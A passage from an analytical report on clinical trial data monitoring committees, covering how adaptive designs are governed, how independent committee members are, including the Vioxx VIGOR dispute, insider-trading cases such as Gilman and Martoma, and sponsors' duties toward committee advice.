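The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and the companies did so in May 2015, after 243 of the planned 378 events had occurred. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the trial had ended too early to judge whether the drug met the stricter 40% limit. The disclosure therefore misled people about a benefit and left the original safety question open.

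The LIGHT trial had a data monitoring committee and a plan to limit access to interim results. Neither protected the trial, because the sponsor legitimately had the results and then had a commercial reason to use them.

### Publishing part of a seamless cancer trial

Cancer researchers often publish interim results deliberately. One well-known case, KEYNOTE-001, began in 2011 as a small trial to find a safe dose of Merck's drug pembrolizumab. Investigators kept adding expansion cohorts, groups of patients with a particular cancer or test result, until more than 1,200 people had enrolled. They published early melanoma results in 2013 while other cohorts continued. The trial supported US approvals in melanoma in 2014 and lung cancer in 2015. In 2016 three FDA oncologists, Prowell, Theoret and Pazdur, wrote in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that they had identified more than 40 large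 first-in-human cancer trials of this kind.

There are good reasons to publish. Many cohorts have no control group, the doctors already know what each patient takes, and people with a fatal cancer may want to know at once that tumors are shrinking. Publishing a finished melanoma cohort also does little harm to a separate lung cancer cohort.

Publishing a cohort's results does more harm if the trial later randomizes patients with the same cancer. Patients who have read about high response rates may refuse to risk being assigned to the control group, or leave the trial when they find out they are in it. Doctors may start referring different kinds of patients. If the sponsor also includes the published cohort in the final comparison, that comparison will rest partly on the results that persuaded the sponsor to run it.

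Selective attention to the best-looking results makes this worse. Suppose a drug shrinks tumors in 20% of patients whatever the cancer, and the sponsor opens ten cohorts of 20 patients each. There is about a 60% chance that at least one cohort will have a response rate of 35% or more. If the sponsor publishes that cohort's results first and then expands it, the next patients will probably respond at a lower rate. Excluding the published patients from the confirmatory test keeps their high response rate from inflating the result, although the new patients and their doctors will still have read the paper.

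### Who makes the change, and who knows the rule

The simplest safeguard is to give the decision to people who already see the unblinded results. In E20, ICH recommends that the data monitoring committee also make the adaptation recommendations, with at least one member who understands the statistics of the design. The committee tells designated people at the sponsor what to change, such as the new sample size, and the sponsor makes the change without seeing any results.

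Other trials use a separate adaptation body. The FDA described one in its 2024 draft guidance on committees, and Dragalin's outline of E20 (2020) listed "DMC alternatives in adaptive setting" as a topic. A separate body keeps choosing a dose apart from protecting patients, which matters because a committee that helped pick the high dose may be slow to admit that the dose causes strokes. But with two bodies, more people know the results, and an adaptation body that sees only effectiveness data could choose the more dangerous dose. One committee with extra expertise seems better for most trials, since it has to weigh benefits against harms anyway.

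Sponsors can also limit what a change reveals. Under E20, they can put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, open only to designated staff who do not run the trial. They can tell hospitals that recruitment is continuing without giving the new total. Regulators can still check the full rule, so the sponsor cannot invent one later. But patients have a right to know that the trial may change, and a listed company can hardly pay for 225 more patients without telling its investors. For a change as visible as VALOR's, a sponsor can probably do no more than withhold the exact thresholds.

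If the sponsor wants access to the interim results, ICH asks for a "compelling rationale" at the planning stage. As few people as possible should see the data, none of them should help run the trial, and the sponsor should record who saw what. Regulators can compare results from before and after the change, but this check is weak in a small trial because chance alone can make the two sets of results differ.

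### E20's status and the industry's case for wider access

ICH endorsed the E20 draft on 25 June 2025, and the FDA published it for comment that September. The European comment period closed on 30 November 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. Eglovitch's (2026) report on ICH's June 2026 assembly, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, did not mention E20. E20's status could have changed at the next assembly, which ICH scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026.

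The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs remained in force alongside the E20 draft, because a draft does not replace regional guidance. According to *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, the 2019 guidance sets out principles for designing, running and reporting these trials and advises sponsors on what to submit to the agency. The FDA says that E20 will represent its current thinking once it is final. Under the draft, the sponsor has no access to interim results unless it can justify an exception.

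Companies have long argued for exceptions. A drug industry working group (Gallo and colleagues, 2006) contended that some decisions need knowledge an outside committee lacks. The choice between two doses may depend on what the company can manufacture, what regulators have said about another trial, and how the drug would compete with existing treatments. A committee of heart specialists may choose a dose that the company cannot produce or would never sell. The group proposed letting a few senior people with no other role in the trial see the results needed for that one decision.

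ICH accepts much of this for exploratory trials, where the sponsor will test its choice again in a separate trial. Its example is an early study of many doses, which may need judgments from several of the sponsor's departments. The argument is weaker for a confirmatory trial, because there may be no later trial to correct a biased result. The sponsor can also explain its manufacturing limits and commercial plans to the committee, and exclude doses it could not sell, before anyone sees the data.

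European companies and trade groups praised the draft E20 guideline overall but objected that sponsors must do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). ICH's demand is reasonable when a change depends on the interim effect, since such a trial has more ways to go wrong. It is harder to defend for a blinded increase in sample size, which reveals almost nothing and can keep a trial from ending without an answer.

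## How independent are committee members of the companies that appoint them?

The sponsor of a company trial usually picks and pays the committee. The law firm King & Spalding calls the committee "an independent body convened by the sponsor" in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep out people with large financial ties to the company, but they do much less about a member who hopes for more work from it. Researchers have hardly studied whether that hope affects a committee's advice.

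### How members get the job

Under CTTI's charter outline, the sponsor or its management group chooses the committee and the statisticians who serve it. If the company in the heart trial needs three cardiologists and a statistician, its medical director will probably start with people she knows, such as investigators from earlier trials or members of a past committee who were easy to work with. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 committee members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK, many of whom described recruitment as somewhat exclusive. Inviting acquaintances favors people the company already finds reasonable, though there is nothing corrupt about it.

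Companies normally pay members a fee and their travel costs. In *A joint industry-sponsored data monitoring committee model for observational, retrospective drug safety*, four members of a shared committee declared payments from AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Novo Nordisk for serving on it. The fee for one trial gives a member little reason to change their advice, because even if the company pays by the meeting, a member who votes to stop the trial loses only a few meetings' pay.

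The prospect of another appointment may matter more. CTTI says the committee's minutes and reports should go to the sponsor after the trial, as needed. The company can then read how the members reasoned, and it also picks the next committee. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) suggests that when members disagree, the committee can describe their views to the sponsor without saying who held them. This protects a dissenter only if the minutes also leave out the names.

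### Which ties the rules allow

The FDA's definition of independence rules out significant financial ties, so most of the debate is about smaller or older ties. Calis and colleagues set out CTTI's case for accepting minor ties that members disclose. Some of them had an interest in flexible rules, since one worked for Merck and two for companies that run trials for sponsors. Others came from the FDA, NIH and universities.

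CTTI gives earlier service on another of the sponsor's committees as an example of a minor tie. Its current recommendations include a gap of several years between committees, but the 2017 article by Calis and colleagues does not mention one, so the article's example would cover a statistician who finishes one of a company's committees in June and joins another in July. Both versions are examples rather than firm limits.

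In a trial of a mosquito repellent in Kenya, committee members "generally have no ongoing financial relationship" with the commercial sponsor, according to the protocol, *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent to reduce malaria*. Candidates must disclose ties to the sponsors and their competitors. The wording allows exceptions, and it doesn't exclude someone whose consulting job for the sponsor ended last month.

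Members disclose their ties with the sponsor to the sponsor itself, so a company that has paid a member helps to judge whether the payment matters. CTTI recommends that members declare new ties at every meeting, which would reveal a contract signed halfway through the trial but not one signed after the last meeting.

### What researchers have measured

The obvious place to look for American members' ties to companies is Open Payments, a US government database of what drug and device companies give to doctors. According to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*, it covers anything worth more than $10. In 2014, 40% of US physicians and more than 60% of cancer specialists received at least one such payment. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for committee members.

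Open Payments would be an awkward tool for studying committee members' financial ties to companies. Its entries give little detail about the service a doctor provided, so a researcher could struggle to tell a fee for monitoring a trial from a fee for marketing advice. Most committee statisticians are not physicians, so the database would miss them. Other countries' records are often worse. Many national databases let doctors opt out, and by one estimate UK companies name the recipient for only 55% of the value they transfer.

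CTTI surveyed 143 committee members and organizers, ran focus groups with 43 people and then held a two-day meeting of 54 experts. Members generally reported that they could work independently. This is somewhat reassuring, since members know best whether a sponsor pressured them. But people are poor judges of their own bias, and a member who had adopted the sponsor's outlook would also feel independent.

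In 2013 the US health department's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, reviewed all 44 large, multi-site NIH trials that finished in 2009 and 2010 and carried potential risk. It used meeting records, membership lists, surveys and interviews. The trials' monitoring committees met regularly, and 91% of meetings led to a recommendation. The inspectors' main concern about independence was that NIH staff took part in closed sessions, which made the committees look less independent of the agency funding the trials. They asked NIH to specify when its staff should attend, and NIH agreed. The study's summary gives no figures on members' financial ties, so it can't be used to tell whether members of NIH's committees had fewer ties than members of companies' committees.

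*Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations* reports on another survey, by Patti Tereskerz, an ethicist at the University of Virginia. Members of ethics boards were among those who wanted tougher requirements for committees. She also pointed to a lack of information about how committees work.

No one appears to have counted how often companies reappoint the same members, or tested whether members with ties give different advice. The second question would be hard to answer even with good records. If committees without ties recommended stopping 10% of trials and committees with ties recommended stopping 7%, a researcher would need about 1,350 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two sets of trials would also have to be similar in other ways, which they wouldn't be if companies chose their most familiar experts for their riskiest drugs. The lack of evidence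 is therefore a poor guide to whether ties do harm.

### VIGOR

The best-known dispute over members' ties concerns VIGOR, a trial that Merck began in January 1999. Merck hoped to show that its new painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was easier on the stomach than an older one, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this family of drugs, reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, with no placebo group. Merck appointed a committee of five, chaired by Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

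*Timeline* (2007), a chronology by the US broadcaster NPR, covers the committee's meetings. In October 1999 the members saw fewer ulcers and less bleeding on rofecoxib, as Merck had hoped. In November they mostly discussed heart problems. Of about 4,000 patients in each group, 79 on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, the trends were "disconcerting" but the number of events was small, and the members voted to continue the trial and meet again in a month. In December the risk on rofecoxib was still twice as high. They again voted to continue, but told Merck to prepare a plan for analyzing the heart results before the trial ended.

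The numbers were not that small, since the formula from the section on stopping rules gives a z-score of about 3.5 for 79 against 41. CAST's committee stopped two drugs at a z-score of 3.22, after 48 cases. Committees look at many side effects, which makes it more likely that one will show a large gap by luck. With twenty unrelated side effects, the chance of at least one gap this large would still be only about 1%.

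The committee later told NPR that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, as low-dose aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question. Curt Furberg, a trial expert at Wake Forest University, objected that there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart. The answer mattered less to the patients in the trial than to doctors outside it, because under either explanation, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen, which treated their arthritis about as well.

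A better defense of the decision is that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the gut, which can also kill. A committee with no ties to the company might have weighed the two risks and continued the trial. Furberg and two other experts NPR interviewed thought in retrospect that the trial should have stopped early.

*Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post, quotes at length NPR's reporting on the members' ties. Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. He listed it on a disclosure form dated 7 February 2000, after the committee's last meeting. On 15 February he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx, for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day. Some patients were still taking the trial pills when he signed the contract in March.

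Another member told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the committee, but later found that he had given talks for the company's speakers bureau in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee also attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. One of the company's lawyers said her presence did not stifle discussion.

Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout, that the committee had finished its task before he joined the advisory board, and that he deeply resented any suggestion of a conflict. Nobody has shown that the ties changed a vote. The contract came after both votes, so it could have influenced them only if he expected it. But the contract was probably the larger financial interest. It was worth up to $60,000, while the couple would have lost about $18,000 if Merck's shares had fallen by a quarter.

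The contract also overlapped with the decision about when to analyze heart problems. The committee had asked for an early analysis, but Merck wanted to wait and combine the results with those of other trials. Weinblatt, to his credit, pushed for an immediate one. In February he and Merck compromised on an analysis of events reported by 10 February, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. The cut-off for stomach and gut problems was a month later.

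The first published report, in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, counted rofecoxib's benefits for longer than its harms. It included 17 of the 20 heart attacks on the drug. The complete heart attack rates, given in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, are 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. The three missing heart attacks were too few to conceal a gap that large, but the report also left out many other kinds of heart and circulation problems.

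According to *Timeline*, a Merck memo of July 2000 mentioned the three heart attacks, and the company told the FDA about them in October. When the journal's editors learned of the memo in 2005, they published an expression of concern about the article. The trial's authors answered that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The editors replied that the date appeared to have been chosen shortly before the trial ended. The editors have the better case, because a date chosen after a Merck employee had heard the committee discuss a doubled risk is a weak safeguard, even if it was chosen in good faith.

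Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) reports that the committee of another rofecoxib trial, on preventing colon polyps, had recommended stopping the trial because of a significant rise in heart and circulation problems. The trial had a placebo group, so naproxen could not explain the difference.

Merck has always denied acting improperly, including in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), a letter from its spokesman to a medical journal. A 20-month review led by the former federal judge John Martin concluded that management "acted with integrity". Merck spent about $21 million on the review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Martin may well have been right, but readers had to trust a reviewer whom Merck was paying, just as they had to trust the committee.

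### Are experienced members worth their ties?

Companies and many trial specialists defend the current system mainly by arguing that independent experts are scarce. *Data monitoring committees* (DeMets, 2013) describes a serious shortage of trained and experienced people. Experience is also very important in this job. ISIS-1's committee avoided losing a useful drug by not overreacting to early deaths, when a less experienced committee might have stopped the trial. Calis and colleagues consider earlier committee service essential for a chair, and people who have served before have usually served for companies.

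But the shortage does not justify every tie. A rule against any payment at all would exclude most American cancer specialists, while a rule against owning the sponsor's stock or advising it on the same drug would exclude far fewer. In 1999, for example, it should not have been hard to find a rheumatologist without Merck stock. The way sponsors recruit also contributes to the shortage. If they mostly invite people with experience, and people mostly gain experience by being invited, the pool will stay small.

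Members also have reputations to protect, and a professor who ignored clear evidence that a drug was killing people would risk a career for a modest fee. That risk probably deters flagrant misconduct, but it works less well for judgment calls, because colleagues cannot see the closed session and may never learn about a member's ties to the company. The ties in the VIGOR trial became widely known in 2006, more than six years after the votes and nearly two years after the drug left the market.

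Critics are right to worry about repeat business, even without anything like a bribe. Furberg said that Weinblatt's consulting deal could look like "a payback for being a loyal, supportive investigator". But a member may simply like the company's scientists, enjoy the work and want to seem sensible. Someone who has spent years helping companies develop drugs may also share their belief that a promising drug deserves more time. That belief is often correct, which makes it harder to recognize as a bias. The bias would matter most in trials like VIGOR, where the evidence of harm was strong but open to another explanation.

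### What would make members more independent?

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the members. In REVEAL, a trial of Merck's cholesterol drug anacetrapib, the regulatory sponsor was a research unit at the University of Oxford whose staff do not accept honoraria or consulting fees. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* reports that Merck's representatives on the steering committee had no vote. This puts an institution with its own rules between the company and the trial. However, few universities could run a trial of that size, and a unit that depends on company grants has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

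As a smaller step, a professional society could nominate members. CTTI already wants societies to keep databases of experienced people. A company could describe the expertise it needs, the society could propose names, and the company could reject someone only for a stated conflict. The members would owe their appointment to the society. The company would still pay, perhaps through the society, and would lose the chance to pick people it knows to be good. That seems acceptable for a trial that will decide whether a drug is sold.

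Cooling-off periods would deal with the problem that VIGOR exposed. A member could agree not to take consulting work, speaking fees or stock from the sponsor for, say, two years after the trial ends. This rule would have little downside, because it excludes nobody from serving. It would put off some experts who earn a lot from consulting, but they are the people whose independence is most in doubt. A similar wait before joining another of the sponsor's committees would reduce repeat appointments, but it is harder to justify because it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

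Public disclosure is cheaper still, but may do less. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* describes the evidence on whether Open Payments has changed what companies pay doctors as mixed. Earlier state databases in the US led to very little switching from brand-name drugs to generics. Disclosure would still let readers of a trial report discount a committee's reassurance if its chair owned stock in the sponsor, and let researchers count repeat appointments. Charters would also be useful, because they should contain the rules on conflicts, but outsiders rarely see them. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, could study only a convenience sample of 13.

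Training new members would ease the shortage of members that companies cite to defend ties. In CTTI's survey, only 6 of 72 members had received any formal training, and 68 did not know of a training program. Only one of the 22 people interviewed for *Ethical preparedness* had trained specifically for committee work. CTTI recommends that each committee include at least one newcomer, who would learn by watching its meetings, including closed sessions. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA's draft also urges sponsors to address members' training needs before the first meeting. But newcomers trained by the sponsor may adopt its outlook, so it would be better for a university or professional society to train them.

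Injured patients can sue committee members, and so can a company whose drug the committee helped to stop. DeMets warned that members often have no indemnification, a promise that someone else will cover their legal costs and damages. Without it, a member may decline to serve or may choose whichever recommendation seems least likely to end in court. Usually only the sponsor can afford to make this promise, which creates another tie between the member and the company. The promise should therefore cover advice that the company dislikes, and the company should not be able to withdraw it. Calis and colleagues left indemnification out of their recommendations, saying that it needed more thought.

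The contract can also undermine independence if the company reuses its standard consulting agreement. A consultant works for the client, who can usually end the arrangement, limit the work and control what the consultant says about it. A committee member may have to tell that client that its most valuable drug is dangerous. A suitable contract would fix the fee in advance and stop the sponsor from dismissing members over their advice. Calis and colleagues apply part of this reasoning to the independent statistical group, saying that a sponsor must not use its contract to limit the analyses the group can run for the committee.

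## What keeps members from trading on what they know?

Committee members promise to keep interim results secret, and anyone who trades on those results or sells them to a trader can be punished under US securities law. Both safeguards rely mostly on members' honesty, because nobody monitors their calls. In the best-known breach, a committee's chairman passed trial data to a hedge fund manager for more than a year, though the fund made its money from information he got through another job for the sponsor.

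### Why unfinished results are worth money

Suppose the maker of the heart tablet has no other important product. Its shares cost $20, because investors think the trial has an even chance of success and expect the shares to be worth $35 if it succeeds and $5 if it fails. Halfway through, a committee member sees results that raise the chance of success to 90%. She could now pay $20 for shares that she knows are worth about $32 on average. She could profit just as well from bad results by selling the shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back after the price falls.

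Real share prices can move even more. Shares in Five Prime Therapeutics rose more than 300% in 2020 after good news about a cancer drug. The share prices of large companies with many products usually move less.

US law has no separate offense for trading on confidential clinical trial information. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, use the general ban on fraud in buying and selling shares. For the ban to cover trading on information, that information must be both material and nonpublic. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against a consultant to C4 Therapeutics, a drug company, quotes the company's policy, which defines information as material if people could reasonably expect it to affect the share price, and as nonpublic until investors generally can get it. A closed report on a listed company's main drug would usually meet both definitions.

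Someone who owes a duty of confidentiality, as a committee member does, breaks the law by trading on such information. Tipping off a trader can also be illegal, but under *Dirks v. SEC*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, only if the person who gives the tip gains something personally. Pooler (2018), dissenting in the hedge fund case, *United States of America v. Martoma*, calls a paid tip the easiest case to prove and argues that the personal-gain requirement also protects people from prosecution over a slip of the tongue. A committee member who carelessly mentions over dinner that a drug looks good may therefore break the charter without committing insider trading.

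### The bapineuzumab case

Elan and Wyeth tested bapineuzumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in a phase 2 trial between 2006 and 2008. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the trial's safety monitoring committee. Elan also paid him about $79,000 for advice on the drug in 2007 and 2008. He earned about $1,000 an hour working for an expert network, a firm that arranges paid conversations between specialists and investors.

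Through the network, Gilman met Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at CR Intrinsic, an affiliate of the hedge fund firm SAC Capital. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* of March 2013, Gilman earned about $108,000 from 59 consultations with the two firms, 42 of them with Martoma. The men planned their calls around the committee's meetings, and two took place within about three hours of a meeting. When a meeting was postponed in September 2007, Gilman suggested delaying their call "until there is more to discuss".

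Elan sent the committee slides on doses and side effects before each meeting. Gilman once emailed Martoma the trial's dropout rate under the heading "For Your Eyes Only". He had copied the figures from a slide, including its arithmetic errors. The expert network had told Gilman not to discuss bapineuzumab, so he and Martoma gave the network false subjects for their calls, including Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis.

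Until July 2008, Gilman leaked safety data that he had as the committee's chairman. The SEC does not specify whether the slides containing this data compared patients on the drug with patients on placebo. In the spring, he told Martoma that the drug was "reasonably safe for a drug of its kind", according to the FBI's account in Financial Advisor's *Well Known Neurologist Passed Tips in SAC Insider Trading Case, SEC Says*. By the end of June, CR Intrinsic and SAC held about $700 million of Elan and Wyeth securities, although two of CR Intrinsic's analysts had argued against the investment.

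The companies had announced encouraging headline results on 17 June and planned to present the details at a conference on 29 July. Elan chose Gilman as the presenter, so it had to show him the full effectiveness results, which he went through with the company on 15 and 16 July. On 17 July Elan emailed him a 24-page presentation marked "Confidential, Do Not Distribute". That afternoon he discussed the results with Martoma by phone for an hour and 45 minutes, then sent him the file and its password. Prosecutors said that Martoma also flew to Michigan two days later to review the slides in Gilman's office, according to *Star witness takes stand in insider trading case of SAC's Martoma* (Raymond, 2014).

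On Sunday 20 July Martoma spoke for about 20 minutes with SAC's owner, Steven Cohen. The funds began selling the next day, and by 29 July they had sold more than $960 million of Elan and Wyeth securities, some of them short. On 30 July Elan's shares fell 42% and Wyeth's 12%. The SEC (2012) alleged a benefit of $276 million, with about $82 million in profits and $194 million in avoided losses.

The committee's data had apparently been of little use to Martoma. On 30 June, after more than a year of tips about safety, he expected Elan's shares to rise from about $35 to more than $40. On 13 July he and Gilman spent more than an hour and a half discussing side effects in the completed trial, but the funds did not start selling until he had the effectiveness results. If Gilman had known only what the committee knew, the funds might well have kept their shares and lost the $194 million.

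Gilman agreed to pay the SEC more than $234,000 and to testify, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. He told the jury in January 2014 that he had leaked confidential information about the drug's safety and effectiveness. The jury convicted Martoma in February, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018. Pooler dissented, objecting mainly to the jury instructions on whether Gilman could have benefited simply by giving a tip to a friend. The other judges agreed that the instructions were wrong but thought the jury could have convicted Martoma on another ground.

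CR Intrinsic and its affiliates paid $601.7 million to settle the SEC's claims. The SEC's *CR Intrinsic Agrees to Pay More than $600 Million in Largest-Ever Settlement* (2013) lists about $275 million in gains, an equal penalty and $52 million in interest. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges. SAC also agreed to plead guilty to fraud over its employees' insider trading, as part of criminal and civil settlements totaling $1.8 billion. Cohen denied wrongdoing and faced no criminal charges.

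### Other people with access to trial results

Gilman is the only committee member among the people in the table.

| Person | Role in the trial | Committee member? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidney Gilman | Chairman of the committee, later presenter of the results | Yes | Settled with the SEC and avoided prosecution |
| Yves Benhamou | Doctor on the steering committee for Albuferon, a hepatitis C drug | No | Pleaded guilty to securities fraud, obstructing justice and making false statements |
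| Daniel Catenacci | Lead investigator for Five Prime's cancer drug | No | Settled with the SEC in 2021 and faced criminal charges |
| Usama Malik | Chief financial officer of the sponsor, Immunomedics | No | Pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2023 |
| Songjiang Wang | Director of statistical programming at a sponsor, Merrimack | No | Jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison |
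| Hong Wang | Consulting biostatistician for a sponsor, C4 Therapeutics | No | Charged in January 2026, with no plea or verdict apparently public since |

Benhamou's case is the closest to Gilman's. According to Courthouse News' *Trading Charges From Clinical Drug Trial*, prosecutors said that a hedge fund manager, Joseph Skowron, gave him €5,000 in cash at a conference in 2007 and paid for a hotel room in New York. Skowron learned that a patient had died and that two more had suffered serious side effects. Benhamou then phoned to say that part of the trial was closing, and seven minutes after the call Skowron told a trader to sell all the fund's shares in the sponsor, Human Genome Sciences. The shares fell 44% days later, and the fund avoided $30 million in losses. When the SEC investigated, Skowron allegedly gave Benhamou another $10,000 and told him to deny everything.

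A steering committee normally stays blinded, but it still has to hear that a trial, or part of one, is stopping, and that news can be enough to trade on. Malik's case was similar. Reuters' *Former Immunomedics CFO pleads guilty to insider trading* (2023) reports that he told his girlfriend about Immunomedics' decision to halt a breast cancer trial early because its drug was working, before the public announcement in April 2020. She bought shares and sold them at a profit. The monitoring committee can keep its figures secret, but people at the sponsor have to hear its recommendation to stop before the public does.

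The statisticians had direct access to the results. Songjiang Wang exchanged trial information with Jason Chan, director of biostatistics at another company, Akebia Therapeutics, according to WestfordCAT's *Westford man convicted of securities fraud and conspiracy to commit securities fraud* (2018). Each could then trade shares in the other's employer, which looks less suspicious than trading shares in his own.

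C4 hired Hong Wang, the consultant discussed earlier, to analyze data from a cancer drug trial and help prepare the results for investors. The SEC alleges that C4 told him at 9:02 a.m. on 20 November 2023 that new data were ready, that he confirmed at 11:05 that he had extracted them, and that he bought his first 2,000 shares at 11:25. He allegedly bought 160,430 in all, nearly half of them hours before C4 announced good results on 12 December. The share price more than doubled in two days, for a gain of about $490,000, mostly on shares he had not yet sold. He faces three counts of securities fraud, and the Justice Department's *Biostatistician Charged with Insider Trading* (2026) notes that he is presumed innocent. His first court appearance was due on 27 January 2026, according to Willkie's *Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charge New Jersey biostatistician with insider trading* (2026).

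### Which safeguards would have helped?

Written promises did not stop Gilman. His contract with Elan, the committee's guidelines and the expert network's rules all required him to keep the trial's data secret. Hong Wang had signed a contract that prohibited trading on C4's information and had completed the company's insider-trading course three months before he allegedly started buying. Such documents are still worth having because they remind honest people of the rules and help prosecutors prove that a defendant knew them.

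A ban on owning or trading the sponsor's shares is easier to enforce than a ban on misusing information, because the sponsor can ask members for brokerage records and doesn't have to prove what they knew when they traded. A ban on trading might have deterred Catenacci, who the SEC (2021) says bought 8,743 shares shortly after learning the results and made $134,142. It would not have stopped Gilman, who sold information to someone else who did the trading.

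To prevent tips, members should do no paid work for investors while they serve and until the results are public. The expert network banned only the topic of bapineuzumab, which was easy to evade because nobody checked what the men discussed. Under a complete ban, the 42 consultations would have been violations whatever their stated subject. Some specialists would dislike losing $1,000 an hour, and sponsors already complain about a shortage of members. But a temporary ban seems a modest restriction in return for access to a trial's confidential data. It would not stop someone willing to take secret cash payments.

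Sponsors can also limit how many people know the results and how long they have to use them. Elan gave the full results to Gilman, who already had two other jobs connected with the trial, about two weeks before the public saw them. It could have chosen a presenter who did not talk to investors, or briefed Gilman only a day or two before the conference. Neither change would have stopped his earlier leaks of safety data, because he needed that data to do his job as chairman.

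Market surveillance is the only one of these safeguards that does not depend on the insider's cooperation. Arnold & Porter's *SEC and DOJ Flex on Life Sciences Insider Trading* (2026) describes software that regulators use to look for unusual trades and for links between traders and people with inside information. The SEC's market surveillance staff helped with the Catenacci case, and the agency charged him 13 months after the announcement. Charging Martoma took more than four years, even though the funds' sales made up over 20% of trading in Elan during the last week. Surveillance probably works best against an amateur who suddenly buys a stock he has never owned. Large funds trade every day and can usually offer another reason for a sale.

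### How often do members leak?

One well-known case in decades of committee work is reassuring, but it isn't enough to estimate how often members leak. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have served, and regulators find only the leaks that leave evidence. If, for example, 10,000 people have served and regulators catch one leaker in 50, a single known case would suggest about 50 leakers, or one member in 200. At that rate, a company that ran 40 trials with five committee members each could expect one leak.

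The cases are also weak evidence on whether committee members are more trustworthy than other people with access, because far more people work for sponsors or treat trial patients than sit on committees. Final results are also usually worth more to traders than a committee's interim data, as they were to Martoma.

Securities law also does not cover the leaks that matter most to the trial. Gilman's tips cheated the investors who bought Elan's shares from the funds, but there is no sign that they changed how doctors treated patients or judged the drug. A member who privately tells the sponsor's medical director that the heart tablet is ahead could bias the rest of the trial. Market regulators have no reason to look for such a leak if nobody trades on it, and a sponsor that is a public body has no shares to trade.

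## Must the sponsor follow the committee's advice?

The sponsor does not have to follow the committee's recommendations. Calis and colleagues want the two sides to agree if they can, but leave the decision to the sponsor if there is an impasse. A sponsor has strong reasons to heed a warning that its drug is killing people. It has much weaker reasons to keep paying for a trial just because the committee sees no need to stop, and some companies have ended such trials to save money.

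### How advice becomes a decision

The sponsor can have the data monitoring committee report to the trial's steering committee instead of to the company. The FDA's draft *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), finalized in 2006, describes this arrangement. The sponsor keeps some influence over the decision because it appoints the steering committee, but the investigators on that committee are also responsible for their own patients.

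Some academic trials add a duty to explain decisions that go against the advice. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a trial in people whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The steering committee makes the final decision, but it sends the monitoring committee's reports to the ethics board and must tell the board if it departs from any part of the advice. The protocol also sets two conditions for ending the trial after the first 80 patients. One is that fewer than half of the experimental group have had complete surgery. The other is that major complications are at least 20 percentage points more common in that group.

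The form of the advice affects how easily a sponsor can reject it. Calis and colleagues discourage committees from voting and prefer that they work toward consensus. If a committee voted three to two to stop the heart trial, the company could side with the two members who voted against stopping.

The firewall also makes it harder for a sponsor to reject advice. The company's medical director cannot judge advice to stop without seeing some of the results, which unblinds her. If the trial then continues, critics can question every later decision she makes about it. The FDA therefore suggests that the sponsor limit who sees the data behind the advice until it has decided whether to follow it.

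### What holds a sponsor back

A sponsor can't easily keep a committee's safety advice to itself. According to the FDA's 2006 guidance, if a committee recommends changing a trial because of a serious and unexpected adverse event, the sponsor must investigate whether the drug caused it. If so, the sponsor must report the finding to the agency and to all the trial's investigators, who generally have to tell their ethics boards. The FDA also requests, but does not require, reports of safety recommendations about less serious harms, such as advice to lower a dose.

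US regulations also require a drug company to stop a trial once it decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to patients. It must do so within five working days of deciding that the trial should end. A company could avoid this deadline by disagreeing with the committee, but it would then have the committee's written warning in its files. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, and lawyers for injured patients would want them too.

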